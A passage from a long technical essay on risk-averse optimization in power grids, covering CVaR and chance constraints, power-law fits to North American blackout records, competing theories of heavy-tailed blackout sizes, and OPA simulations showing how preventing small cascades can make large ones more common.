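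On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the mean yield was 0.904 when the forester maximized yield, 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. Newman and colleagues describe the reduction in yield as a few percent at most, but at α = −5 the share of the forest lost to fire and firebreaks grows by a sixth, from 0.096 to 0.112.

They also warn that the cost could be larger if firebreaks are expensive, or in Doyle and Carlson's resource model. The resource model matters because it fits real fires better. Manning and colleagues agree that giving large events extra weight can cut off the power law.

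### The price in the three-hazard example

In the three-hazard example of the resource model, suppose the designer minimizes the average *squared* loss, so that a loss of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a loss of 1. The best division then gives each hazard a share of the resource proportional to the cube root of its probability instead of the square root. The rare hazard's share rises from 7 to 13 percent.

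| What the designer minimizes | Common loss | Occasional loss | Rare loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.42 | 4.50 | 13.49 | 1.82 |
| Average squared loss | 1.69 | 3.64 | 7.56 | 1.92 |
| Average fourth power of loss | 2.04 | 3.23 | 5.01 | 2.17 |
| Largest loss | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Squaring the losses cuts the worst one by 44 percent and raises the average by less than 6 percent. Further caution raises the average more for each unit cut from the worst loss. Going from the fourth power to an equal split lowers the worst loss by only 2.01 but raises the average by 0.83. A designer who has ignored large losses can therefore reduce them at first with only a small increase in the average, but eliminating the difference between rare and common losses requires a large increase.

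### Conditional value at risk and chance constraints

Power engineers often use another risk-averse measure, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. In the three-hazard example, if the designer minimizes average loss, the worst 5 percent of events are the 1 percent in which the rare hazard strikes and another 4 percent in which the occasional one does. Their average loss is (1 × 13.49 + 4 × 4.50) / 5, or about 6.3. The squared-loss division lowers this to about 4.4.

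For the worst fraction q of cases, the general formula is

CVaR_q(X) = min over z of { z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / q }

The best z is the loss at which the tail begins, 4.50 in the example. The formula suits large calculations because adding CVaR to a linear problem keeps it linear, so ordinary solvers can still handle it.

The choice of q matters a great deal. Suppose blackouts happen in 1 percent of hours, and an operator minimizes CVaR over the worst 5 percent. That tail includes every blackout, so CVaR is 20 times the average loss. Using it raises the weight on every blackout by the same factor, which leads to more protection overall but doesn't shift protection from small blackouts to large ones. To do that, the operator has to choose a tail narrower than the total probability of a blackout.

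A *chance constraint* limits how often something goes wrong:

P(loss > d) ≤ η

where d is the tolerated loss and η the permitted probability of exceeding it. Like the British target for reserve shortfalls, it places no limit on how bad the exceptions are. In the three-hazard example, the division that minimizes average loss already keeps losses above 5 down to 1 percent of events, and it would still do so if the rare loss were 1,000.

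### What caution costs on a grid

In optimal power flow, a chance constraint replaces a fixed limit. An operator might require a line to stay within its rating with 99 percent probability, given the uncertainty in the wind forecast. CVaR can be limited in a similar way or included in the cost being minimized.

In *Risk-Sensitive Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, Madavan, Dahlin and colleagues (2025) minimize the cost of generation and reserves plus the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the cost of cutting off customers after a line failure. On a three-node grid, the schedule based on average cost came to $991 an hour and cut off 31 MW in total across the modeled failures. When they used the worst 10 percent of cases, the cost rose by 11 percent to $1,104 and no customers lost power. They note that this schedule is effectively the one a preventive security rule would produce, though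 with looser emergency limits on the lines. The N-1 rule can therefore be seen as an extreme form of risk aversion applied to a list of single failures.

Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, tested both approaches over a much longer period. They modeled 13 gas plants that back up offshore wind. Each hour the operator can raise total output by 1.5 gigawatts, lower it by the same amount or leave it alone, so a late decision can leave demand unmet. They fitted their model to demand and wind data from 2006 to 2020, computed the best operating rule for each goal, and simulated the results year by year. Unmet demand cost 30 times as much as fuel. Adding up their yearly figures for 2006 to 2020 (they left out 2014) gives these changes from the rule that minimizes average cost:

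| Operating rule | Unmet demand | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint: shortfalls in at most 0.5% of hours | −22% | +2% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −38% | +14% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −74% | +38% |

Here too the first reductions were cheap and the later ones expensive. The figures add up unmet demand over many hours, so they don't show how much the single largest shortfall shrank. Khojaste and colleagues also found that no rule could prevent every shortfall with 13 plants, and that doing so required a fourteenth. A risk-averse objective can make operators start plants earlier, but it can't make up for having too few.

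Some studies find no trade-off. *CVaR-Guided Decision-Focused Learning and Risk-Triggered Re-Optimization for Two-Stage Robust Microgrid Operation* (2026) trained forecasting models with CVaR, and the resulting schedules for small local grids had both lower cost and lower CVaR than the alternatives. This can happen when the alternatives did not already have the lowest possible average cost on the test days.

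### Training learned controllers on the worst runs

In reinforcement learning, engineers usually train a controller to improve its average score over all simulated runs. To use CVaR, they can train it to improve the average of only the worst few percent, or they can keep the overall average as the goal and set a limit on CVaR. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes supply-chain studies that set such a limit when training software to manage stock. The worst results improved considerably, often with only a small loss of average profit.

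Training of this kind is still rare for power grids. Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, report that virtually all the standard methods in local power distribution optimize the average score. They found only three power-system studies in which the software learned the whole distribution of scores. Their own controller estimates ten points on that distribution but trains its main policy on their average. Learning the distribution doesn't make a controller risk-averse unless engineers give the bad outcomes more weight. For safety, their controller relies on a second policy that takes over when a classifier predicts a voltage violation.

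Few simulated runs produce extreme losses. Out of 1,000 runs, ten make up the worst 1 percent and one makes up the worst 0.1 percent. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) addresses this by fitting a standard tail curve to all losses above a lower threshold and extrapolating to estimate the more extreme ones. In tests on financial hedging, software trained this way behaved much like software trained on ordinary CVaR when markets were normal, and lost less when they were extreme.

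The extrapolation may work less well for cascades, because small losses don't necessarily lie on the same curve as large ones. In the three-line example, the harmless tree falls at lower loads give no sign of the blackout at 201 MW. The method also requires the average loss in the tail to be finite, which means the tail exponent must be above 1 unless losses have a maximum. Forest fires have an exponent of about 1/2, so their average is finite only because a fire can't be larger than the forest, and any estimate of that average depends heavily on the maximum size.

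### Hazards missing from the model

CVaR gives some protection against wrong probabilities. The 6.3 in the three-hazard example is also what the average loss would be if the rare hazard caused 20 percent of events and the occasional one caused the rest. More generally, CVaR over the worst 5 percent equals the highest average loss possible if each event may be up to 20 times as likely as the designer thinks. But a hazard that is absent from the model has a probability of zero, which multiplying cannot raise, so it gets no weight however risk-averse the designer is.

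Madavan and colleagues show the effect on a 24-node test grid, where they changed the assumed failure probability of one line and kept the other lines at 0.0014.

| Assumed probability that the line fails | Cost of the planned schedule per hour | Largest loss of load (zero probability = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,042.85 | 100 |
| 0.001 | $1,042.94 | 41 |
| 0.01 | $1,113.93 | 30 |

Giving the failure a probability of one in a thousand cut the largest loss of load by 59 percent and raised the cost by nine cents an hour. Raising the probability tenfold added another $71 to the cost and reduced the loss by much less. Including the hazard mattered more in this case than estimating its probability accurately. But the costs leave out reserves, and part of the first improvement may be artificial, because a calculation that gives the failure zero probability has no penalty for cutting off more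 customers than necessary after it.

Planners can't list every combination of weather and faults the way they can list every line. To generate some of the missing combinations, Kang and Liu (2026), in *Dispatch-Embedded Long-Term Tail Risk Assessment and Mitigation via CVaR*, took 30 years of German wind, solar and demand records and used a statistical model of how these vary together to create 200 artificial years, some with conditions more extreme than any on record. They then calculated CVaR for the cost of emergency power and looked for periods in which a seasonal energy store should release more. This method helps with long spells of low wind that aren't in the records, but it can't add a kind of failure that the model doesn't represent, such as a faulty protection relay.

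Estimates of loss can also be wrong. In *Compound Climate Risk-Aware Electricity Dispatch*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods often assess the risk after a storm hour by hour. These methods may therefore give a brief outage much the same weight as one that lasts into a heat wave, when people depend on air conditioning. The researchers instead follow each local power line until it is repaired, and they tested this method on outage records from Puerto Rico, including those from Hurricane Fiona in 2022. The method assumes that once the weather is known, repair times on different lines are independent. If the lines share repair crews, long outages on many lines at once could be more common than it predicts.

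A stricter approach does not assume that the estimated probabilities are right. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) defines a chance constraint that must hold for every probability distribution within a chosen distance of the estimated one. The guarantee holds in practice only if the true distribution lies within that distance. A larger distance covers more estimation errors but permits fewer actions.

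Robustness to errors in the model differs from aversion to large losses. In a stock-control example from *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a manager who cares only about the average reorders when two or fewer units remain, while a strongly risk-averse manager reorders at five or fewer. Both restock to eight units. A method designed for errors in the model changes the restocking level instead of the reorder point.

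### When conditions change

Newman and colleagues conjecture that risk-averse designs also cope better with distribution shift and design flaws. The largest patches in these designs are smaller, so less burns if sparks start landing in them or if a gap in a firebreak joins two patches. Newman and colleagues did not test this, but the three-hazard example is consistent with it. The squared-loss division has the lower average loss once the rare hazard is about 2.7 times as common as the designer assumed. If the hazard is five times as common, that division averages 2.16, compared with 2.30 for the division that minimizes average loss at the assumed frequencies.

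Khojaste and colleagues ran a more realistic test by fitting their model to data up to 2020 but running the simulation through 2023. In the last three years, the rule that minimized average cost left about 3.6 times as much demand unmet per year as before. The CVaR rule for the worst 10 percent had cost 14 percent more than the average-cost rule in the earlier years, but in the later ones it cost only 0.2 percent more and reduced unmet demand by 91 percent. The chance constraint reduced unmet demand by 48 percent and cost 7 percent less than the average-cost rule. The extremely cautious CVaR rule for the worst 1 percent still cost 24 percent more.

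These results support the conjecture for changes in demand and wind, which the model already included. The simulation had no line failures or cascades. Starting gas plants early helps with any shortage of power, but it does little for a city whose last transmission line has tripped.

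## What blackout records show about large failures

Blackout sizes have a heavy tail. In North America, a blackout ten times larger is only about seven to fourteen times rarer, and the largest blackouts probably cause most of the long-run harm. Researchers disagree about why the tail is heavy, and the records are too short to show whether learned controllers have made large blackouts more or less common.

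### How to fit a tail

Researchers look for a power law by plotting the share of blackouts larger than each size, with both axes on logarithmic scales. A power law appears as a straight line whose steepness is the tail exponent α. Fitting the line by eye is unreliable, because small blackouts usually don't follow the power law and there are only a handful of events at the largest sizes. Many studies therefore use a method that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published in 2009.

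The researcher first picks a lower cutoff, x_min, and ignores all smaller blackouts. The maximum likelihood estimate is the exponent that would make the remaining sizes most probable:

α = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Here n is the number of blackouts above the cutoff and x_i are their sizes. Suppose the cutoff is 300 MW and four blackouts exceed it, with sizes of 400, 600, 1,000 and 3,000 MW. The four values of ln(x_i/300) add up to 4.49, so α = 4 / 4.49, or 0.89. The standard error is roughly α/√n, so it takes about 100 blackouts to estimate the exponent to within 10 percent.

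To choose the cutoff, the researcher repeats the calculation for every candidate and picks the one with the smallest maximum gap between the fitted curve and the data. Raising the cutoff describes the very largest blackouts better but leaves less data.

The last step tests how well the power law fits the data. A computer draws many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and calculates p, the share that fit it worse than the real data do. If p is below about 0.1, the researcher rejects the power law. A higher p makes the power law plausible but doesn't confirm it, because another curve may fit just as well.

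### North American blackouts from 1984 to 2006

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) applied this method to 22 years of reports to NERC. Utilities had to report uncontrolled losses of 300 MW or more and outages that affected more than 50,000 customers for an hour, among other events. The table gives the results for load shed, the amount of demand that lost power.

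| Grid | Cutoff | Blackouts above cutoff | Tail exponent α | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 850 MW | 123 | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Western | 260 MW | 102 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Eastern | 245 MW | 204 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.04 |

The Eastern grid has the lowest exponent, 0.82, but its fit fails the test. Carreras and his coauthors attribute the poor fit to a shortage of large Eastern blackouts, and when they fitted a line by inspection, they got 0.94. The lower exponent is therefore weak evidence that the East has a heavier tail than the West. The combined exponent is higher than both regional ones, possibly because its cutoff is more than three times as high. If the tail gets steeper at larger sizes, a higher cutoff will give a higher exponent.

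The evidence for a heavy tail is stronger than the evidence for any particular exponent. In *Large Blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar studied the same period after adjusting blackout sizes for growth in demand and population. A power law with an exponent of 1.2 fit the load-shed data well (p = 0.84). A Weibull curve, a generalization of the exponential, predicted far too few of the largest blackouts.

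### Whether the average is finite

Estimates based on the number of customers affected differ more. The newest is in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020), which used US Department of Energy reports.

| Study | Period | Cutoff (customers) | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carreras and colleagues | 1984–2006 | 90,000 | 0.82 |
| Hines and colleagues | 1984–2006 | 291,000 | 1.14 |
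| Clauset and colleagues | 18 years | 230,000 | 1.3 |
| Nesti and colleagues | 2002–2018 | 140,000 | 1.31 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, which is the dividing line between a finite and an infinite average. Each doubling in size changes the contribution to the average by a factor of 2^(1−α). At α = 1.3, blackouts that affect 200,000 to 400,000 customers therefore contribute 19 percent less than those that affect 100,000 to 200,000, and the total over all sizes is finite. At α = 0.82, they contribute 13 percent more, and the total grows without limit. For α above 1, the average size of the blackouts above the cutoff is

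mean = α · x_min / (α − 1)

The mean is 4.3 times the cutoff at α = 1.3 and 8.1 times at α = 1.14, so small errors in the exponent have large effects on the mean even when it is finite.

As with forest fires, a maximum size keeps the true average finite. But if α is below 1, the average depends mainly on that maximum, a blackout of the whole grid, which may never have happened. The average also takes a very long time to measure. For Western blackouts above 100 MW, which occur about five times a year, Carreras and colleagues estimated a mean of about 1,500 MW and a standard deviation of 4,500 MW. In a simulated resampling of the record, the average for a single year came within 500 MW of the true mean 15 percent of the time, and the average for a decade did so slightly more than half the time. They advise against using mean blackout size, and against CVaR because it is also an average. Planners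 can calculate CVaR in a model where they have specified the possible losses, but they can't check the result against a few decades of blackouts.

Local networks have the same problem. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, estimated the cost of outage events at five US utilities and found tail exponents from 0.73 to 1.47, with the lightest tail at a mainly urban utility. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) instead measures an event's size by its number of separate outages, and finds that this also follows an approximate power law.

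Taking logarithms makes such data much easier to handle, because the logarithm of a power-law quantity has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) proposes an index that adds up the logarithms of the customer-minutes lost in large events. Estimating the index within 10 percent takes about 200 large events, which the five utilities record in one and a half to five years. Without the logarithm, the same accuracy would require between 800 and 420,000 events, depending on the utility and on the assumed shape of the tail beyond the largest event so far. One utility would need about 1,200 years of data. However, the logarithm gives the largest events much less weight than they would have in proportion to their actual harm.

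### Which blackouts do the most harm

Carreras and colleagues compared the risks of medium and large Western blackouts by multiplying their probability by their cost. They classed blackouts of 100 to 1,000 MW as medium and those above 1,000 MW as large. About a quarter of the blackouts above 100 MW were large, and one above 10,000 MW happened about every 11 years.

| Assumed cost | Largest blackout in the data | Risk from medium blackouts | Risk from large blackouts |
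|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 30,390 MW | 3 | 8 |
| Proportional to size^1.5 | 30,390 MW | 60 | 700 |
| Proportional to size | 150,000 MW (hypothetical) | 3 | 16 |
| Proportional to size^1.5 | 150,000 MW (hypothetical) | 60 | 3,300 |

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Large blackouts carry more risk than medium ones in every row, by a factor that ranges from less than 3 to 55. Carreras and his coauthors prefer the power of 1.5 because they think larger blackouts also last longer. Hines and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and duration, although the duration records are poor. The first row is therefore a safer estimate of direct costs, and even there large blackouts account for almost three-quarters of the total. A controller that prevented every medium blackout but made large ones 40 percent more common would therefore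 increase the total risk.

### Trends and recent years

Hines and colleagues expected large blackouts to become rarer between 1984 and 2006, because utilities were adopting much better computers and communications. They found no decrease, even after excluding blackouts caused by hurricanes, ice storms and other extreme natural events. They also found too little evidence to conclude that large blackouts had become more common. The median number of reported blackouts affecting more than 50,000 customers rose from 11.5 to 23.5 a year after 1998, but much of the increase was in smaller events, which utilities may have reported more often. The new technology may still have helped, since rising demand might otherwise have made large blackouts more common.

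Blackouts were 3.9 times as frequent between 3 and 7 p.m. as between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. This may be because grids carry more power in the afternoon and have less spare capacity, but storms are also more common then, and the study could not separate the two causes.

Weather has dominated the largest losses in recent years. US customers went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, nearly twice the annual average of the previous decade, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). Major events, such as Hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton, accounted for 80 percent of those hours. Other interruptions stayed at about two hours a year, so a record of only ordinary outages would not have shown the increase.

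NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts only two non-weather disturbances in its serious Category 3 from 2020 through 2024. Its records do not cover the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025. In the most severe supply emergencies, customers went without 828 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2020, 1,016 in 2021, 96 in 2022, none in 2023 and 0.1 in 2024. An operator who had installed new software at the start of 2023 could have pointed to a near-total drop in these losses, but a single winter storm like that of February 2021 would have reversed it.

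NERC's next annual report, which the American Public Power Association summarized in June 2026, found that the grid had remained reliable in 2025 but that new risks were reducing the margin for error. Conventional power plants were unavailable because of breakdowns 9.2 percent of the time, compared with a usual 7 to 8 percent. This left operators with smaller reserves. In February 2025, data centers cut their demand by 1.8 gigawatts after a fault on a transmission line, as Utility Dive reported. The Western grid also had a "significant outage" in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), which promised a public report on it. (WECC oversees reliability in the West.)

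### Highly optimized tolerance and self-organized criticality

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) can reproduce the blackout data. Stubna and Fowler fitted a HOT model in which blackouts spread along a line and engineers distribute barriers to minimize the average cost. The model gives a tail exponent of exactly 1, close to the Western estimate. But that exponent comes from the assumption that blackouts spread along a line, and on a real grid a fault can overload equipment far away. Stubna and Fowler also got a better fit when they let the engineers misallocate some barriers, so the data don't support a perfectly optimized grid.

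The main rival theory, self-organized criticality, does not require an optimizer. In its standard example, grains of sand fall at random onto a pile and make it steeper until some of the sand slides. Small slides are common and large ones are rare, and together they keep the pile close to the slope at which an avalanche of any size can start.

*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) suggests that power grids behave similarly. Demand grows by about 2 percent a year and uses up margin, much as falling grains steepen a sandpile. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the parts that failed, which restores some of the margin. These two processes keep the grid near the point where cascades of all sizes occur. If this is right, a better controller may make the grid safer only temporarily, because growing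 demand will use up the margin it creates. The OPA simulation builds this mechanism into a model grid.

Their evidence came from 427 blackouts between 1984 and 1998. The distribution of sizes closely matched that of avalanches in a simulated sandpile. It hardly changed when they left out the half of the blackouts that weather had triggered, which suggests that the state of the grid mattered as well as the trigger. Blackout sizes also seemed to be correlated over long periods. The Hurst exponent, which measures such correlation, was about 0.6, where 0.5 means none. With more data, Carreras and colleagues later found values of 0.60 and 0.62 in the East but only 0.46 and 0.53 in the West. The evidence for long-term correlation is mild in the East and inconclusive in the West.

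Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, objected that the times between blackouts didn't fit the theory of self-organized criticality. They argued that under this theory the waiting times should be exponentially distributed, as they are when random triggers occur at a constant rate. In data through 2002, they found more long gaps than an exponential distribution would produce, and about 30 percent of blackouts happened in July and August.

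The 2016 paper replies that the rate of blackouts changed slowly over the years. If it was equally likely to take any value between r₀ and r₁, then

P(gap longer than t) = (e^(−r₀t) − e^(−r₁t)) / ((r₁ − r₀)t)

For North America, the fitted rates range from one blackout every five weeks to one every six days. When the rate varies this much, gaps of more than 60 days are nearly three times as common as they would be at a constant rate with the same average gap, so random triggers can explain the long gaps. According to the paper, waiting times depend on what disturbs a system, not on whether the system is critical. This answers the objection, but it also means waiting times can't confirm self-organized criticality. The summer peak is not a serious problem for the theory either, since Hines and colleagues found that blackouts unrelated to storms were spread almost evenly over the year.

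### Blackouts and city sizes

Nesti and colleagues propose that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city populations do. A few cities are far larger than the rest, and US city populations have a tail exponent of 1.37 ± 0.08. The exponent for blackouts, measured by customers affected, is 1.31 ± 0.08.

Their model represents each city as a point on a network and goes through three stages:

1. **Planning.** Every resident uses one unit of power. Generating costs rise with output in such a way that the cheapest plan, ignoring line limits, is for every city to generate the same amount. The power that each line carries under this plan becomes its emergency limit. Operators may use only a fraction λ of that limit in normal operation, so a higher λ means less margin.
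2. **Operation.** Optimal power flow finds the cheapest schedule that respects the normal limits. Large cities import power from small ones.
3. **Emergency.** One line fails at random and its power shifts to the others. Any line above its emergency limit can trip, starting with the most overloaded. If the network splits into islands, each island cuts generation or demand until the two match.

The largest blackouts in this model come from cases in which one city is so large that the others hardly matter. Suppose that city uses 600 MW, the network has six points and λ is 0.9. Each of the other five points generates 90 MW and the city generates the remaining 150 MW. If a cascade cuts off two of the points, the city loses 180 MW. In general, if the city's island keeps k of the n points, the shortage is

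S = λ · y · (n − k) / n

where y is the city's demand. A city twice as large loses twice as much power, so blackouts have the same tail exponent as cities:

P(S > x) ≈ C · x^(−α)

The grid's layout and margin affect only C. Raising λ from 0.7 to 0.9 makes blackouts above any large size about 40 percent more common if the same lines fail. At certain values of λ, C jumps because more lines fail or the city's island becomes smaller. An optimizer that uses up margin therefore makes large blackouts more common in this model, but it doesn't make the tail heavier. Nesti and colleagues conclude that strengthening the grid would reduce large blackouts only modestly, and that local generation and storage might help more.

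Simulations support parts of this account. Replacing the heavy-tailed city sizes with evenly distributed ones eliminated the heavy tail of blackouts. On a model of the German grid, 90 percent of blackouts at λ = 0.9 involved a single split of the network, as the theory predicts. But that model, with fewer than 600 points, did not produce a power law. The theory treats city sizes as random, while real cities stay the same size from one blackout to the next, and a network with fixed city sizes needs around 10,000 points to show the heavy tail.

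The other estimates for customers affected, especially 0.82, also make the match between 1.31 and 1.37 less impressive. The match could have a simpler cause, because a hurricane that hits a large city cuts off many customers even without a cascade. City sizes can hardly explain the heavy tail at one of Ahmad and Dobson's utilities, which serves only 11,612 customers in Iowa, although their measure also counts how long each outage lasted.

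The three theories imply different effects from a controller that cuts everyday costs. Under HOT, the controller may shift protection away from rare hazards and lower α. Under self-organized criticality, any gain in safety may disappear as demand grows. In the city-size model, α stays the same and C rises if the controller reduces margin. An exponent near 1 is compatible with all three, so researchers need to test them by observing what happens after operators change how they run a grid.

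### How long it would take to detect a change

Suppose large blackouts happen once a year on average and a new controller doubles the rate. An analyst wants at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling. If blackouts are independent, the square root of their number has a standard deviation of about 0.5, whatever the average. Over T years the doubling raises the expected square root from √T to √(2T), an increase of 0.41√T. The test needs an increase of (1.64 + 0.84) standard deviations, so

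0.41√T = 2.49 × 0.5, which gives T ≈ 9 years

After nine years the analyst would expect 9 blackouts at the old rate and 18 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 15. This assumes that the old rate is known exactly. If the analyst has to estimate both rates from equally long records, the uncertainty is larger, and the analyst needs about 18 years of records from before the change and 18 from after.

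Changes in the rate of rarer events take proportionally longer to detect. For Western blackouts above 10,000 MW, which happen every 11 years or so, detecting a doubling would take about a century even with a known baseline. Smaller changes also take longer to detect. For events that happen once a year, detecting a 50 percent increase would take about 31 years. Slow changes in the underlying rate, like those in the 2016 paper, would lengthen all these times.

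Analysts could instead look for a change in the tail exponent, α. Distinguishing α = 0.7 from a known value of 1 takes about 50 events above the cutoff, or ten years of Western blackouts above 100 MW. Local utilities record 40 to 134 large events a year, so they could detect the same change in about a year. But the largest of those events come mostly from extreme weather, and a learned system that schedules power plants has little effect on weather damage to local lines.

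Combining records from many grids would shorten the wait, but researchers still couldn't tell from the records alone what caused a change in the rate. While operators have been adopting learned forecasts, power plants have broken down more often, data centers have grown, solar farms and batteries have replaced older generators, and utilities have prepared their plants better for winter. The public reports describe triggers such as storms and equipment failures, and many lack the detail to show whether a cascade occurred. To isolate the effect of a learned controller, researchers would also need to know which software was in use, what it did, and how much margin the operator kept before and after installing it.

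## Simulated grids that grow and adapt over decades

Outage records are too short to show how a new controller affects the largest blackouts, but a simulation can cover centuries. The best-known one is OPA, named for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska, whose researchers built it. In OPA, demand grows each year while engineers strengthen the lines that fail. In one OPA experiment, better handling of small overloads eventually led to more large blackouts. Some other measures did not have this effect, so the outcome depends on how a measure works.

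### One day in the model

OPA combines a fast process, the cascade, with a slow one, the growth of the grid. In the version that Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, describe, each simulated day has five steps:

1. Average demand rises by 0.005 percent, or about 1.8 percent a year. Demand at each place also varies at random around its average.
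2. Each line may trip at random, with a small probability p₀.
3. A simple form of optimal power flow reschedules the generators. Cutting off customers carries a heavy penalty, so the schedule does this only when it cannot meet the limits otherwise.
4. Each line that became overloaded during step 3 trips with probability p₁. If any line trips, the model returns to step 3. If none does, the cascade is over.
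5. If customers lost power, engineers raise the limits of the lines involved, typically by 7 percent.

The model also adds power plants when generating capacity falls to about 20 percent above demand.

An upgrade of 7 percent offsets about 3.7 years of demand growth. For the grid to keep pace over the long run, engineers must strengthen the average line about once every 3.7 years. In the basic version of OPA they do this only after blackouts, so the average line must be involved in a blackout about that often. In this model, better operation can change which blackouts happen, but it cannot eliminate them.

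### Why the grid settles near its limits

*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) uses a simpler model to show how the risk of a cascade depends on load. The model has 1,000 identical parts with random loads, and each part fails if its load exceeds 1. A small disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and each failure adds another 0.0004 to every other part's load.

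| Average load | Further failures caused by each failure | Chance that nothing fails | What large cascades look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Extremely rare |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Sizes roughly follow a power law |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | All 1,000 parts fail in 80% of cases |

At the critical load of 0.8, each failure causes one more on average. Cascades usually die out below this load, but one that gets going above it tends to spread through the whole system.

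In OPA, a grid stays near such a point because growing demand uses up margin and upgrades after blackouts restore it. This is the mechanism behind self-organized criticality. In one run, average line loading settled at about 70 percent of the limit.

### Preventing small cascades

David Newman, Carreras and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, used OPA to test what happens when operators get better at handling small problems. (This is not the Newman who designed the risk-averse forest.) In their simulations of a standard 118-node test grid, overloaded lines could not trip when 10 or fewer were overloaded. With more overloads, lines could trip as before. This rule represents operators who can fix a few overloads in time but not many at once.

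After the grid had adapted, blackouts with 1 to 10 line outages were 40 percent less common. Those with no line outages or more than 10 were 110 percent more common, and the total fell by only 15 percent. These percentages imply the following numbers for every 100 blackouts without the measure:

| Line outages in the blackout | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 83 | 50 |
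| None, or more than 10 | 17 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

The measure does more harm than good if blackouts in the second row cost, on average, more than about 1.8 times as much as those in the first. The second row includes blackouts both with and without line outages. In a blackout without line outages, the schedule cuts off customers to keep the remaining lines within their limits, and the loss may be small. The 110 percent increase therefore doesn't measure large blackouts alone. But Dobson and colleagues plot the same experiment by number of line outages and confirm that the larger cascades became more common.

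The upgrade cycle helps explain the result. Lines that no longer trip in small blackouts don't get upgraded afterwards, while demand keeps growing. Eventually more lines are close to their limits at the same time, so a disturbance is more likely to overload more than 10 at once. Upgrades then follow these larger blackouts instead of small ones.

David Newman and colleagues tested a stronger version of the measure on a 382-node grid, and the harm took more than 13 simulated years to emerge. This is an example of margin erosion, because the measure made the grid safer at its initial load, but the load did not stay at that level.

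The three-line city shows how such a delay can arise. Suppose it draws 180 MW and demand grows by 2 percent a year. After a little over five years, demand passes 200 MW, the next fallen tree causes a blackout, and the utility builds another line. Now suppose a new controller can start local generators quickly enough to prevent a blackout at any load up to 240 MW. The city then goes another nine years without a blackout, so a utility that builds only after blackouts adds no lines in that time. When a fallen tree does cause a blackout, the city loses a fifth more power than it would have lost in the earlier one. Any trial in the first 14 years would have shown the controller to be harmless or helpful.

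Ren and colleagues compare this process to widening a road, which relieves congestion until more drivers use it. They distinguish short-term reliability, which engineers calculate for a fixed grid at a fixed load, from long-term reliability, which includes how the grid and its use change in response. They note that almost all studies of grid reliability address only the short term. Growing demand erodes the margin, but traders may also use the capacity of a strengthened line to move more cheap power, in which case the margin could disappear much sooner.

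### Stronger lines, larger reserves and shifted demand

David Newman and colleagues also tested stronger lines and larger generation reserves, and the measures' effects differed. In OPA, making lines stronger can mean lowering p₁, the probability that an overloaded line trips. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues (2019), in *Critical behavior of power transmission network complex dynamics in the OPA model*, studied this on an artificial grid with 1,600 nodes. When p₁ was between about 0.018 and 0.028, blackout sizes could plausibly follow a power law, with a tail that became lighter as p₁ fell. Below that range, they followed a lognormal distribution, which falls off faster at very large sizes.

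Stronger lines therefore made the largest blackouts rarer relative to small ones, whereas preventing small cascades made them more common relative to small ones. This is likely because a lower p₁ makes each trip less likely whether 5 lines are overloaded or 50, while the measure for small overloads stops working when a cascade becomes dangerous.

Customers in OPA can lose power because there is too little generation or because the lines cannot carry it to them. Larger generation reserves directly relieve only the shortage of generation. The larger reserve lasts if engineers raise the margin at which they build new plants, but if they only build extra plants once, growing demand uses up the surplus and the model returns to its usual 20 percent margin.

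Software that shifts demand appears to avoid the trade-off under some conditions. In *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics*, Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020) extended OPA to five-minute steps and added bursts of demand at random places, which made blackouts more frequent. They then added control, in which smart appliances delayed the bursts when total demand was high and made up for them at random times when it was low. As long as the bursts were small, blackouts with control were about as frequent as on a grid without bursts. There were more medium-sized blackouts, but the tail did not become heavier.

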